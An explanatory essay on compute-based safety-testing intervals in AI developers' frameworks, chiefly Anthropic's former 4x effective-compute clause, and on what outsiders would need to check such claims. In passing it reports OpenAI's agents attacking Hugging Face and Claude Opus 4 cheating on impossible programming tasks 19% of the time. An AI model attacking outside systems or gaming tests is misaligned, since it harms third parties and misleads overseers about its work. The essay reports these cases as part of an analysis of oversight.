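# Checking AI developers' effective-compute claims from outside

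## What a compute-based assessment interval is

A compute-based assessment interval is a rule in an AI developer's safety framework that sets how far a model may advance before the developer must test it again for dangerous capabilities. A safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models, such as help with making biological weapons. The interval is measured in "effective compute", a measure of how far a new model has moved beyond an older one, rather than in time, as in most rules about repeat inspection. The developer must run new tests once effective compute has grown by a set multiple. Three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wrote such rules in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic, whose clause was the clearest, dropped it in February 2026.

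### The terms

Computation is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. If a developer runs 10,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training compute is about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Some sources count only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data, while others also count the fine-tuning that follows.

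Better methods and better data achieve the same performance with fewer FLOP. If a new training recipe needs 10²⁵ FLOP to match the test scores the old recipe reached with 3 × 10²⁵, its algorithmic multiplier is 3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this number. A model with twice its predecessor's training compute and a recipe three times as efficient has 2 × 3 = 6 times the effective compute, although someone counting only chips and days would see a doubling.

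The interval is a multiple of the effective compute of the baseline model, the last model to go through full testing. Suppose a developer fully tests model A, then trains model B at 3x A's effective compute and model C at 6x. Under a 4x interval, B doesn't need a full test but C does, even though C has only twice B's effective compute. If the developer could measure each model against its immediate predecessor, it could keep doubling effective compute indefinitely without ever having to run another full test.

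Testing has two levels. A preliminary assessment is a quick check of whether a model has advanced enough to deserve more attention. It might consist of a standard set of automated coding problems. A comprehensive assessment is the full round of dangerous-capability testing. For instance, specialists try to get usable help with a weapon from a version of the model whose refusals have been removed.

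Comprehensive assessments are slow and expensive, so a developer cannot run one on every intermediate version of a model. A fixed calendar spaces them badly, because a company that trains nothing new for six months needs no test, while one whose effective compute grows tenfold in that time may need more than one. Performance tends to improve with training compute along a fairly regular curve, so equal multiples of effective compute should bring roughly comparable steps in capability, and the developer can track effective compute during training. Raw FLOP would be a poor measure because a company that achieved the same step through a better algorithm would not trigger a test. The weakness of this approach is that it assumes capabilities improve smoothly, so a dangerous skill that emerged abruptly could appear between two tests, however carefully the developer had spaced them. Anthropic wrote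 in October 2024 that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale "at present", and allowed that firmer quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

### Anthropic's 4x clause

The wording to study is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025. Anthropic undertook to run preliminary assessments to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have a comprehensive assessment. Either of two conditions was enough:

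- The model performed better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains, by a margin worth 4x or more in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. Elicitation means getting more out of an existing model, for example with better prompts or with software that lets it use tools.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at their discretion. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing. If a model met either one, Anthropic aimed to finish the assessment and the decision that followed "within about a month". The assessment had four parts: mapping the likely routes to catastrophe, running tests against them, trying hard to elicit the dangerous capability, and making informal forecasts of how results would change before the next round.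 Anthropic put the findings in a Capability Report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer used to make the decision.

A footnote carries the definition. An effective-compute increase of K is a performance improvement, on relevant tasks, equivalent to scaling up the baseline model's training compute by a factor of K. In symbols, let C₀ be the baseline's training compute, let f(C) be the score that the baseline's recipe would reach with training compute C, and let P be the new model's score. K is then the number that solves

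f(K × C₀) = P.

Nobody has trained the scaled-up baseline that the left-hand side describes, so the developer fits a trend to models it has trained and extends it to estimate K. The 4x in Anthropic's clause therefore described test scores, expressed in units of compute, and even a perfect count of FLOP would not have shown whether a model had reached it. Anthropic planned to track the measure during pretraining, using a weighted mix of datasets, and gave coding and science as examples. Different weights could give a different K for the same two models.

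In the same footnote, Anthropic called this measurement "an open research question", said it would explore other methods, and added that it might replace effective compute with another metric "in a similar spirit". This was candid and probably a fair description of the science, but it meant Anthropic could have changed its metric between one model and the next without breaking the policy. An outsider told that a model stood at 3.5x would therefore have needed to know which metric produced the figure.

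The second condition was set in calendar time because, Anthropic explained, it had no metric for the effect of post-training improvements. Elsewhere in the document, Anthropic did give an "informal estimate" of 3x a year for post-training enhancements. It multiplied this by 4.2x a year for the training compute of frontier models and 2.8x a year for algorithmic efficiency, which put the pace of AI progress from about 2018 to 2024 at about 35x a year.

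If those rates are a guide to a single company, they suggest how often the clause would have required an assessment. Pretraining progress alone, at 4.2 × 2.8 or just under 12x a year, takes a little less than seven months to reach 4x. At the old pace, the compute condition would therefore have been met at nearly the same time as the six-month condition, and added little to it. The compute condition mattered more if progress sped up. If two years' pretraining progress happened in one, a model would reach 4x in about three and a half months, well before the six-month limit. The two conditions also left a gap, because six months of post-training at 3x a year is worth about 1.7x, so a model just short of both limits could have been almost 7x above its baseline with no comprehensive assessment due.

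Anthropic used effective compute for more than the test schedule, so an error in the measure would have affected other rules too. If a model required stronger security than the company had in place, Anthropic committed not to train another of comparable or greater capability, which it defined as "1x or more" in effective compute relative to that model. If a model was just below a danger threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could allow less further training than the usual 4x. One of the thresholds for automated AI research was also a growth rate, an increase in effective compute of about 1,000x in one year.

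The 4x-or-six-months wording dates from version 2.0, effective 15 October 2024. The calendar limit had been three months, and Anthropic lengthened it, saying that the shorter cycle led its teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones. In its account of its first year under the policy, Anthropic also disclosed that its most recent evaluations had finished three days after the three-month limit. Although the delay was small and Anthropic judged the risk minimal, the public learned of it because Anthropic chose to publish it.

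### The other two clauses

OpenAI's interval comes from its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of its safety framework. Google DeepMind's comes from version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024). Commentators usually give the multiples as 2x for OpenAI and 6x for Google DeepMind. These secondhand figures are less certain than Anthropic's 4x, so anyone holding either company to its number would need the wording from the original document. The last column applies the pretraining rate of just under 12x a year to each multiple.

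| Developer and document | Date | Growth in effective compute between assessments | Time to reach it at the 2018–2024 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta) | 18 December 2023 | 2x (as usually cited) | about 3.4 months |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework v1.0 | May 2024 | 6x (as usually cited) | about 8.7 months |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy v2.0 to v2.2 | 15 October 2024 to 24 February 2026 | 4x, or six months of post-training improvements | about 6.7 months |

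OpenAI's stated interval is the strictest of the three, but that ranking holds only if the companies measured effective compute in the same way. A 2x step on one company's mix of tests may not be smaller than a 4x step on another's.

### What is in force now

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which it called "a comprehensive rewrite". The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and has no effective-compute interval. The old 4x interval still appears in the changelog at the back, where a reader searching for the number could mistake it for a current commitment.

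Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the dangers of all the company's publicly deployed models, and of some internal ones, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic promises a separate analysis between reports if it publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analyzed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that a model used only inside the company could pose risks, from misalignment or automated research, significantly beyond those it has already analyzed.

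The older phrase, "notably more capable", came with a figure of 4x. The newer one, "significantly more capable", has no number, and Anthropic decides for itself whether a model meets it. The 4x figure was definite, but it rested on private measurements that outsiders could not check. They can check a publication date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is dated August, so the next is due by the end of February 2027, and outsiders will be able to see whether it is late. However, no stated amount of progress now obliges the company to test again.

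Anthropic's current policy uses effective compute only once, as an illustration. The policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress, where automation of research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, as a sign that a danger threshold has been crossed. In its example of "double", a baseline year brings 3x more compute and 3x better algorithms, a 9x "effective scaleup", and a year at double the rate would bring something like 81x. This threshold concerns the speed of progress and doesn't set a schedule for tests, but it requires much the same kind of measurement as a compute-based assessment interval. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in a securities filing of 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

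OpenAI issued version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025. In May 2026, it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) to cover its legal duties in California and the European Union, and said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by August OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after OpenAI's own agents had attacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face. OpenAI's most recent account of its practice, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), describes safety reviews before a model moves from research into internal use and again before external release. Changes in how people use a model trigger these reviews, regardless of its compute, so the 2023 interval may no longer bind OpenAI.

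Google DeepMind has since updated its framework to version 3.1. The 6x figure comes from version 1.0 and may not be in the current text.

### Who could tell

Outsiders could tell from the date alone that a Risk Report was overdue, but they would have no similar public evidence that a model had passed 4x without a comprehensive assessment, because the training compute, the algorithmic multiplier and often the choice of baseline are in the developer's own records. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged the general problem in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that people outside the leading companies find it difficult to judge the rate of progress because most research happens inside them.

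He was responding to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had just examined the pace of research at Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. Even with that access, the answer was not clear-cut. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers cannot fully retrace the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors had found most informative. Anthropic had invited METR in, and if a developer let an interval lapse and kept quiet about it, outsiders might have no way to tell.

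## What has to be known to check an effective-compute figure

Suppose a developer announces that its new model has 3.5x the effective compute of its baseline, so no comprehensive assessment is due, and agrees to show an outsider any records they request. Which records to request depends on how the developer calculated the 3.5x. There are two ways to do it, and near a limit such as 4x, the choice of method can determine whether a model exceeds the limit.

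### Two definitions

The product form multiplies the growth in training compute by the gain from better methods:

K = (C₁ / C₀) × m

A new model's effective compute, as a multiple of a baseline model's, is m × C₁/C₀, where C₁ is the new model's training compute, C₀ is the baseline's, and m is the algorithmic multiplier. Anthropic multiplied the same kinds of terms to estimate AI progress at 35x a year.

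The performance form, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used for the 4x trigger, takes K from the equation

f(K × C₀) = P

where f gives the baseline recipe's score at each level of compute and P is the new model's score. The new model's own training compute doesn't appear in the equation at all.

Researchers were already mixing the two forms before any developer wrote a safety framework. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the performance form to define effective compute, imagining that someone had scaled up the models of 2012 until they matched those of 2018. But they estimated the increase at 7.5 million times by multiplying a 300,000-fold increase in computation by a roughly 25-fold gain from better algorithms.

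The definitions agree, and can be mixed safely, if the developer measures m at the new model's own level of performance, on the same tests. The baseline's recipe would then need exactly m × C₁ FLOP to match the new model's score, so f(m × C₁) = P. It follows that K × C₀ equals m × C₁, and dividing by C₀ gives the product form. Measuring m directly at that level would mean training the baseline's recipe with m times the new model's compute. Measuring m on small models and assuming that it holds for large ones takes far less compute.

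Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give good reason to doubt that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models of two designs: the transformer, which underlies today's leading models, and the LSTM, which it displaced. The modern transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. But a group of later refinements to the transformer gave much the same gain at every scale they tried. A multiplier measured in small experiments may therefore be about right for a leading model or much too low, depending on which improvement it captures. Their largest transformer had about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), thousands of times fewer than a leading model, so any estimate of the effect's size in leading models is an extrapolation.

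The same experiments revealed an error in the opposite direction. Gundlach and colleagues got 21.7x when they multiplied the gains from individual changes, but a model with all the changes achieved only 7.9x. A developer who multiplies separately measured gains may therefore overstate K and test too early, while one who relies on small models may understate K and test too late. An outsider can't easily settle the matter from public data either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for algorithmic progress by comparing published models, but had too few starting models across a wide enough range of compute to examine whether that progress depends on scale.

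Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) defend effective compute as a useful abstraction in *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation, but point out that it also conceals whether better algorithms reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they extend what the best models can do, as they may. If a developer measured its multiplier by how much less compute it needed to match last year's scores, that multiplier may be a poor guide to how far a larger model exceeds them.

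### The records behind each definition

| What the checker needs | Product form | Performance form |
|---|---|---|
| New model's training compute, and the stages counted | Yes | No |
| Baseline's training compute, and the stages counted | Yes | Yes, to place the baseline on its curve |
| Algorithmic multiplier, and the experiments behind it | Yes | No |
| Identity of the baseline, and proof of its comprehensive assessment | Yes | Yes |
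| Fitted scaling curve for the baseline's recipe | Only if the multiplier rests on one | Yes |
| Test datasets, their weights and the scores | Those used to measure the multiplier | Yes |
| Date on which the model passed the multiple | Yes | Yes |
| Date on which the assessment ended | Yes | Yes |

For the compute totals, consistency matters more than accuracy. If a developer overcounts both models by 20%, the error cancels in the ratio, but it doesn't cancel if the developer counts fine-tuning for only one of them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, lists the records a developer should keep: the chips assigned to each phase of training, the share of peak speed they achieved, the length of training, the parameter counts, and the estimation method with its assumptions. The list is meant for checking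 a single model against a fixed limit. Anyone checking an interval would need the same records for the baseline, which the developer may have trained a year earlier under different bookkeeping.

For the multiplier, the checker needs to know which changes the developer tested, at what scale, and against which older recipe. The choice of older recipe can decide the result. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, improves in efficiency by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but stays at a constant 2x gain when compared with ordinary transformers. A multiplier is therefore useful for checking an effective-compute figure only if it was measured against the recipe of the actual baseline. The checker also needs to know the performance target. *Algorithmic progress in computer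 vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) notes that progress in image recognition looks slower with a low accuracy target than with a high one.

Multipliers can also come from statistics instead of experiments. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) inferred one by fitting a scaling law to published models. Such a number describes the field's average pace, so a checker shouldn't accept it as a measurement of one company's new recipe.

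The weights given to the test datasets can just as easily move a result across a threshold. Suppose the new model's effective-compute gain is 6x on coding and 2.5x on science, and the developer averages the two on a logarithmic scale. Equal weights give 3.9x, while a 60% weight on coding gives 4.2x. Anthropic gave no weights in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The two dates are needed because Anthropic tied its deadline to when the model reached the threshold, and that date has to be calculated. For example, under the product form, if a 90-day training run at a steady rate produces a model at 6x, the model passed 4x on day 60, but if the final figure is 5x, it passed 4x on day 72 and the deadline moves by twelve days. The date is harder to determine under the performance form, because a half-trained model's score may not accurately reflect the compute already used. In version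 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2023) warned that performance might not scale linearly with compute in the middle of training, and that a model at that stage would not yet have had all its fine-tuning.

Version 1.0 left some room for such errors. Anthropic aimed to design tests that gave warning 6x in effective compute before the danger level, and to run them at every 4x increase, so a model could overshoot a test by a factor of 1.5 before using up the margin. In version 2.0, Anthropic dropped the fixed 6x margin, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support a precise one. The explanation was reasonable, but the change left no stated allowance for an error in K.

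### How much the fitted curve matters

Developers often measure a language model's performance by its loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts text better. Some of the loss would remain however long training went on, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the reducible loss, and it tends to fall as a power of training compute. If L is the reducible loss and a is the exponent, then

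L ∝ C⁻ᵃ, and so K = (L₀ / L₁)^(1/a)

where L₀ belongs to the baseline and L₁ to the new model. Suppose the new model's reducible loss is 7% lower than the baseline's. Then K = (1/0.93)^(1/a). With a = 0.05, K is about 4.3, and a comprehensive assessment is due. With a = 0.06, K is about 3.4, and it isn't. The model and its test results are the same in both cases, and the verdict changes at an exponent of about 0.052.

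These exponents are illustrative and don't describe any developer's models. But K is sensitive to the exponent, because an exponent of 0.05 means raising the ratio of losses to the 20th power. That power also magnifies small errors in the loss. If the loss fell by 6.5% instead of 7%, K at a = 0.05 would drop from 4.3 to about 3.8.

Published exponents vary by at least as much. Gundlach and colleagues obtained 0.093 for their own small transformers. They cite a range of 0.092 to 0.106 from Porian and colleagues, and 0.154 from Hoffmann and colleagues, who used different data and a different tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the units a model reads. A 12% fall in reducible loss corresponds to a 4.0x gain in effective compute with an exponent of 0.092, 3.3x with 0.106, and 2.3x with 0.154. Because the result depends so much on the exponent, a checker would need the developer's own curve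 and the individual training runs it was fitted to, rather than an exponent from the literature.

The checker must also take the exponent and the irreducible loss from the same fit. Suppose the baseline's total loss is 2.400, the new model's is 2.365, and the developer estimates the irreducible loss at 1.9. The reducible loss then falls from 0.500 to 0.465, which is the 7% fall in the example. If a checker sets the irreducible loss at 1.8 but keeps a = 0.05, the fall is only 5.8%, and K drops from about 4.3 to 3.3. Refitting the curve with the lower irreducible loss would also lower the exponent, which would bring K most of the way back. Someone could therefore shift K substantially without altering any data, by mixing values from different fits.

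### Hard cases

The two definitions differ most under distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Suppose the baseline took 10²⁶ FLOP, and the developer uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to distil a small model that scores as well as the baseline would have with five times its compute. Under the performance form, K is 5 and an assessment is due. Under the product form, the ratio of compute is 0.2, so even with a multiplier of 3, K is only 0.6. The multiplier would have to be 25 to give the correct K of 5, and much of it would reflect the compute used to train the larger model. The rules that Erben and colleagues propose wouldn't fix this, because they would count the compute the larger model uses while teaching the small one, but not the compute used to train the larger model itself.

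The performance form handles the small model better, but the result depends on whether the larger model has had a comprehensive assessment. If it has, it is probably the baseline, and the small model is below 1x. If it hasn't, the developer may already have missed an assessment, since Anthropic's clause also covered models kept inside the company. An outsider may not know that such a model exists.

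Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, complicates both definitions. The product form depends on which stages the developer counts, and the learning itself may use only a tiny part of the compute. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program. During training, choosing a move by search took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and learning from that move took about 10¹¹, so counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the total. They would include the search because its results depended on the state of the model at that moment. Reinforcement learning takes a much smaller share of the compute in language models, but the share is no longer negligible. They estimate that post-training took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

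Suppose a baseline took 10²⁶ FLOP, all of it pretraining. Its successor took 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining and 1.5 × 10²⁶ for reinforcement learning, and the multiplier is 1.3. K is then 3.25 if only pretraining is counted and 5.2 if reinforcement learning is counted too.

The performance form is hard to check because the result depends on which version of the model is tested. Anthropic included fine-tuning gains in its 2023 definition of effective compute. In version 2.2 it defined K as an improvement "from a pretrained model" and covered later gains with a separate six-month limit. Those gains can be large. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. On a narrow reading of version 2.2, a gain of that size could have waited up to six months for a comprehensive assessment. But the main text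 referred simply to a model's performance on automated tests, and on that broader reading the gain would have triggered an assessment at once. The Responsible Scaling Officer could have ordered an assessment in either case, but a checker would still have to know which reading the company followed.

Several small releases can together pass the interval even if none does alone. For example, four steps of 1.5x multiply to 5.1x. The rule covers this case, but the evidence may be less clear. If the developer reports only each model's gain over its predecessor, a checker has to multiply the gains, which risks overstating the total, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they multiplied separate gains. Comparing the fourth model directly with the baseline on the same tests avoids this problem.

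The record may also be missing some of the steps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, recommends in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute that a company report only the best variant of each foundation model in a fixed period, such as six months. This would save companies a good deal of work on near-duplicates. But a checker who sees only the best variant at the end of the period can't tell when an earlier one passed 4x.

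An accurate effective-compute figure is misleading if the baseline model never had a comprehensive assessment. Suppose a developer correctly reports that model C has 3x the effective compute of model B. If B had only a preliminary check, and had 3x the effective compute of model A, the last model to be comprehensively assessed, then C is at roughly 9x relative to A and its assessment is long overdue. The checker therefore needs B's test records as well as its name. Under version 2.2, the document to ask for was the Capability Report. It should also show which version of B was tested, because if training continued after the testers examined an early snapshot, that snapshot is arguably the true baseline. If no model has ever had a comprehensive assessment, K has no denominator, and the only sensible course is to carry out a comprehensive assessment.

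### Three kinds of fault

A checker who finds a problem has to say whether it is a wrong number, a method that suits the developer, or an empty promise, because each calls for a different response.

The simplest fault is a false figure, meaning one that is wrong by the developer's own method. For example, a company might report 3.4x when its records show that it left several weeks of training out of C₁ and should have reported 4.4x. It might also name as its baseline a model that had only a preliminary check. To establish such an error, the checker needs the records and the stated method, and can repeat the calculation without judging whether the method is good.

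A developer can also choose a defensible method that favours it. If exponents from 0.05 to 0.06 fit the company's training runs about equally well, it can report the 3.4x that comes from 0.06 without saying anything false. Existing conventions for counting compute allow similar discretion. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Erben and colleagues would excuse developers from tracking in detail any operations that together make up less than 20% of training compute, and they reason that limits such as the European Union's 10²⁵ FLOP work on a scale of tenfold differences. That reasoning is fair for a fixed limit but not for a 4x interval. A model reported at 3.9x with 20% of its compute left out is actually at 4.9x, unless the baseline's count left out the same share.

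A checker can expose a favourable choice by asking for K under every reasonable alternative. If all the answers fall below 4x, the choice made no difference. If some are above 4x and others below, the checker should find out whether the company fixed its method before it saw the results, and whether it used the same method last time. A change of method would be a reason for suspicion but not proof of a breach, since Anthropic had reserved the right to replace its metric. The checker could fairly report only the range, and that the company chose a figure from its lower end.

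Some claims are too vague to be shown false, even with full access. Anthropic qualified its one-month deadline with "ideally" and "about", so it would be hard to say whether an assessment that took 45 days had met it. Its earlier three-month limit was exact, and Anthropic clearly missed it when it overran by three days. Under version 2.2 of the policy, the company would also resolve unintentional ambiguities by following the judgment of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive, and would try to clarify the text in the next update. Someone had to decide such questions, but this rule let the company under scrutiny decide what its own promise had meant.

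Outside readers can sometimes get vague wording improved. In April 2026, after readers pointed out unclear language in version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic issued version 3.1, which defined its threshold for automated AI research more clearly, including what it meant by doubling the rate of progress. The current policy still doesn't give a number for "significantly more capable", so a checker with all of the company's training records could calculate K for a new model but would have no threshold to compare it with.

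## What developers publish about compute and assessment dates

Outsiders without access to a developer's records have to rely on what it publishes with each model. The main document is the model card, or system card, which describes the model, its test scores and the developer's safety checks. In at least three cards between June 2024 and August 2025, Anthropic wrote that new models had not triggered a full round of testing. All three cards give many test scores but don't give the training compute, the algorithmic multiplier or the value of K.

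### Three claims that no full test was due

The earliest is Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, dated 20 June 2024, which supplements its *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024). Anthropic reported that the new model outperformed Claude 3 Opus, its previous best, but did "not trigger the 4x effective compute threshold". It also said that Claude 3 Opus had been through the full protocol, so readers knew the baseline. Anthropic still tested the new model for hacking, autonomous work and help with weapons, and the UK's AI Safety Institute ran its own tests before release. Anthropic reported that abilities in these areas had risen but stayed below its warning levels, but it gave no test scores.

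On 22 October 2024, a week after version 2.0 of its policy took effect, Anthropic published a second addendum, covering an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic wrote in this *Model Card Addendum* that the models "did not trigger the full evaluation protocol", but it didn't name the baseline or say which condition it had checked. It also called its tests of the upgraded Sonnet "comprehensive safety evaluations". The policy by then used "comprehensive assessment" to mean a full round of testing, so a reader can't tell whether the upgraded Sonnet had become the new baseline.

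Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) makes a much clearer claim. It sets out both of the policy's conditions and states that Claude Opus 4.1 met neither relative to Claude Opus 4. An outsider can roughly check the six-month condition, because the card for Opus 4 came out in May 2025 and the addendum in August, but has to take Anthropic's word on the 4x effective-compute condition.

| Input | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, October 2024 | Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 |
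|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | Claude 3 Opus | Not named | Claude Opus 4 |
| Training compute of either model | No | No | No |
| Algorithmic multiplier | No | No | No |
| Value of K | Only that it was below 4 | No | Only that it was below 4 |
| Scaling curve and test weights | No | No | No |
| General test scores | Yes | Yes | A few |
| Scores in risk-relevant domains | Described in words | Described in words | Yes, beside the baseline's |
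| Date the baseline's assessment ended | No | No | No |

### How far the scores go

K is a ratio of compute, so an outsider can estimate it from test scores only by placing them on a curve that relates scores to compute. The Claude 3 family nearly provides one. Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus were a mid-sized and a large model of the same generation, and Anthropic published scores for both. Anyone who knew how much more compute Opus took to train than Sonnet could draw a line through the two points and find where Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell on it.

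A simple way to do this is to convert each score into log-odds, s, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, and to assume that log-odds rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. If Opus took r times the compute of Claude 3 Sonnet, then

K = r^x, where x = (s_new − s_Opus) / (s_Opus − s_Sonnet)

In Anthropic's own test of programming with tools, Claude 3 Sonnet solved 21% of the problems, Claude 3 Opus 38% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64%. The log-odds are −1.32, −0.49 and 0.58, so x is about 1.27, meaning that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was further above Opus than Opus was above Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic gave no value for r, so the last two columns of the table use 3 and 5.

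| Test | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | K if r = 3 | K if r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 43.1% | 60.1% | 71.1% | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 40.4% | 50.4% | 59.4% | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 73.0% | 84.9% | 92.0% | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic's programming test | 21% | 38% | 64% | 4.1 | 7.8 |

If r is 3, Anthropic's claim looks right on three tests and borderline on the fourth. If r is 5, it looks wrong on three of the four. The published scores therefore fit either conclusion, depending on the missing ratio r. They don't show that the claim was false, because a curve fitted to two points is unreliable and Anthropic may have measured K on quite different tests. The programming test deserves extra weight because Anthropic used similar tasks to judge whether the model could work autonomously, one of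 the risks the policy covered.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet also ran faster and cost less than Opus, which suggests that it was a smaller model and that its gains came largely from better methods. If so, its training compute alone would have been a poor guide to K.

Anthropic did not name the baseline for the October release, and the choice of baseline affects the estimate even more than r does. With r at 3, the same calculation puts the upgraded Sonnet 1.5x to 2.5x above the June model, but 4x to 10x above Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic said in June that it had not needed to run the full protocol on the June model, so Opus was the natural baseline unless a full assessment took place between June and October.

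One innocent explanation is that Anthropic built the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same pretrained model as the original, which is probable because both have the same knowledge cutoff (the date at which their training data ends). Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covered gains made without new pretraining through its six-month condition. Whether six months had passed depends on when the Opus assessment ended. Anthropic published its report on those tests in May 2024, five months before the upgrade, but had already summarized its catastrophic-risk assessments in the model card in March, seven months before. The gap is therefore longer than six months if counted from the model card, but shorter if counted from the report.

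The case for Opus 4.1 is more convincing, because its scores had barely changed. It solved an average of 18.4 of 42 hard software problems, against 16.6 for Opus 4, and 18 of 35 hacking challenges, against 16. It did worse on some AI-research tasks, including a reinforcement-learning task on which the best score fell from 0.625 to 0.425. If those tests were representative, K is very unlikely to have been near 4. However, Anthropic said its policy did not require the tests, and it did not publish the measurement behind that decision.

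In May, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 cheated on impossible programming tasks 5% of the time when told not to. The same addendum corrects the figure to 19%. To its credit, Anthropic found and disclosed the error. A mistake of the same proportion in K would turn a true value of 4 into about 1, and because K is unpublished, outsiders would have no figure to question.

### The late assessment of 2024 and the word "routinely"

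Assessment dates should be easy for a developer to publish, because they reveal nothing about its methods. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had overrun the three-month calendar limit by three days. The breach didn't involve the 4x trigger. Anthropic said the extra days had let its teams improve their elicitation, and that the old policy's definition of the interval was ambiguous. It didn't name the model or give the start and end dates, so readers couldn't check the length of the delay.

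Anthropic listed three other shortfalls at the same time. It had replaced some of the autonomy tasks in its policy without updating the policy. Some of its tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before answering. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the 6x safety margin that version 1.0 called for. This last shortfall involved effective compute, but it concerned how far ahead the tests could warn of danger. Anthropic did not report missing a 4x trigger.

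Under version 2.0 of its RSP, Anthropic would "routinely" run a preliminary assessment to check whether a comprehensive one was due. In the October 2024 post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critic objected that "routinely" set no frequency and said Anthropic should promise a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. An employee on Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team replied that the policy already promised this and that the critic's two sentences contradicted each other.

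The critic answered with an example in which "routinely" means once every two months. Anthropic could run a preliminary assessment five and a half months after the last comprehensive one, find that a new comprehensive assessment isn't due, and check again at seven and a half months. It would then be well past six months without having broken its commitment. If the new comprehensive assessment took another month, it would be finished eight and a half months after the last one.

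The critic read the text correctly, though the employee was probably right about what Anthropic intended. The critic agreed that Anthropic surely meant no more than six months, and complained mainly that such wording makes it hard for outsiders to say what a company has clearly committed to. Another participant pointed out that the old rule seemed to require teams to finish within three months of finishing the previous round, which is awkward when nobody knows how long the tests will take. A rule about when to start is easier to keep but harder to check, because a company is more likely to announce the end of an assessment than its beginning.

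The 4x condition was loose in the same way. At the 2018–2024 pace of pretraining progress, effective compute grows about 1.5x in two months, so a developer that measured 3.9x at one check and waited two months for the next would be at about 5.9x by then.

### What Anthropic publishes now

Developers moved from claims about the interval to direct tests and rankings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, published while the 4x clause was still in force, bases the model's safety level on tests of the final version. The model scored well below the level that would have called for stronger safeguards. These results are better evidence than a statement that no test was due, and they don't require K. The section on training describes where the data came from and how Anthropic cleaned it, but doesn't mention compute.

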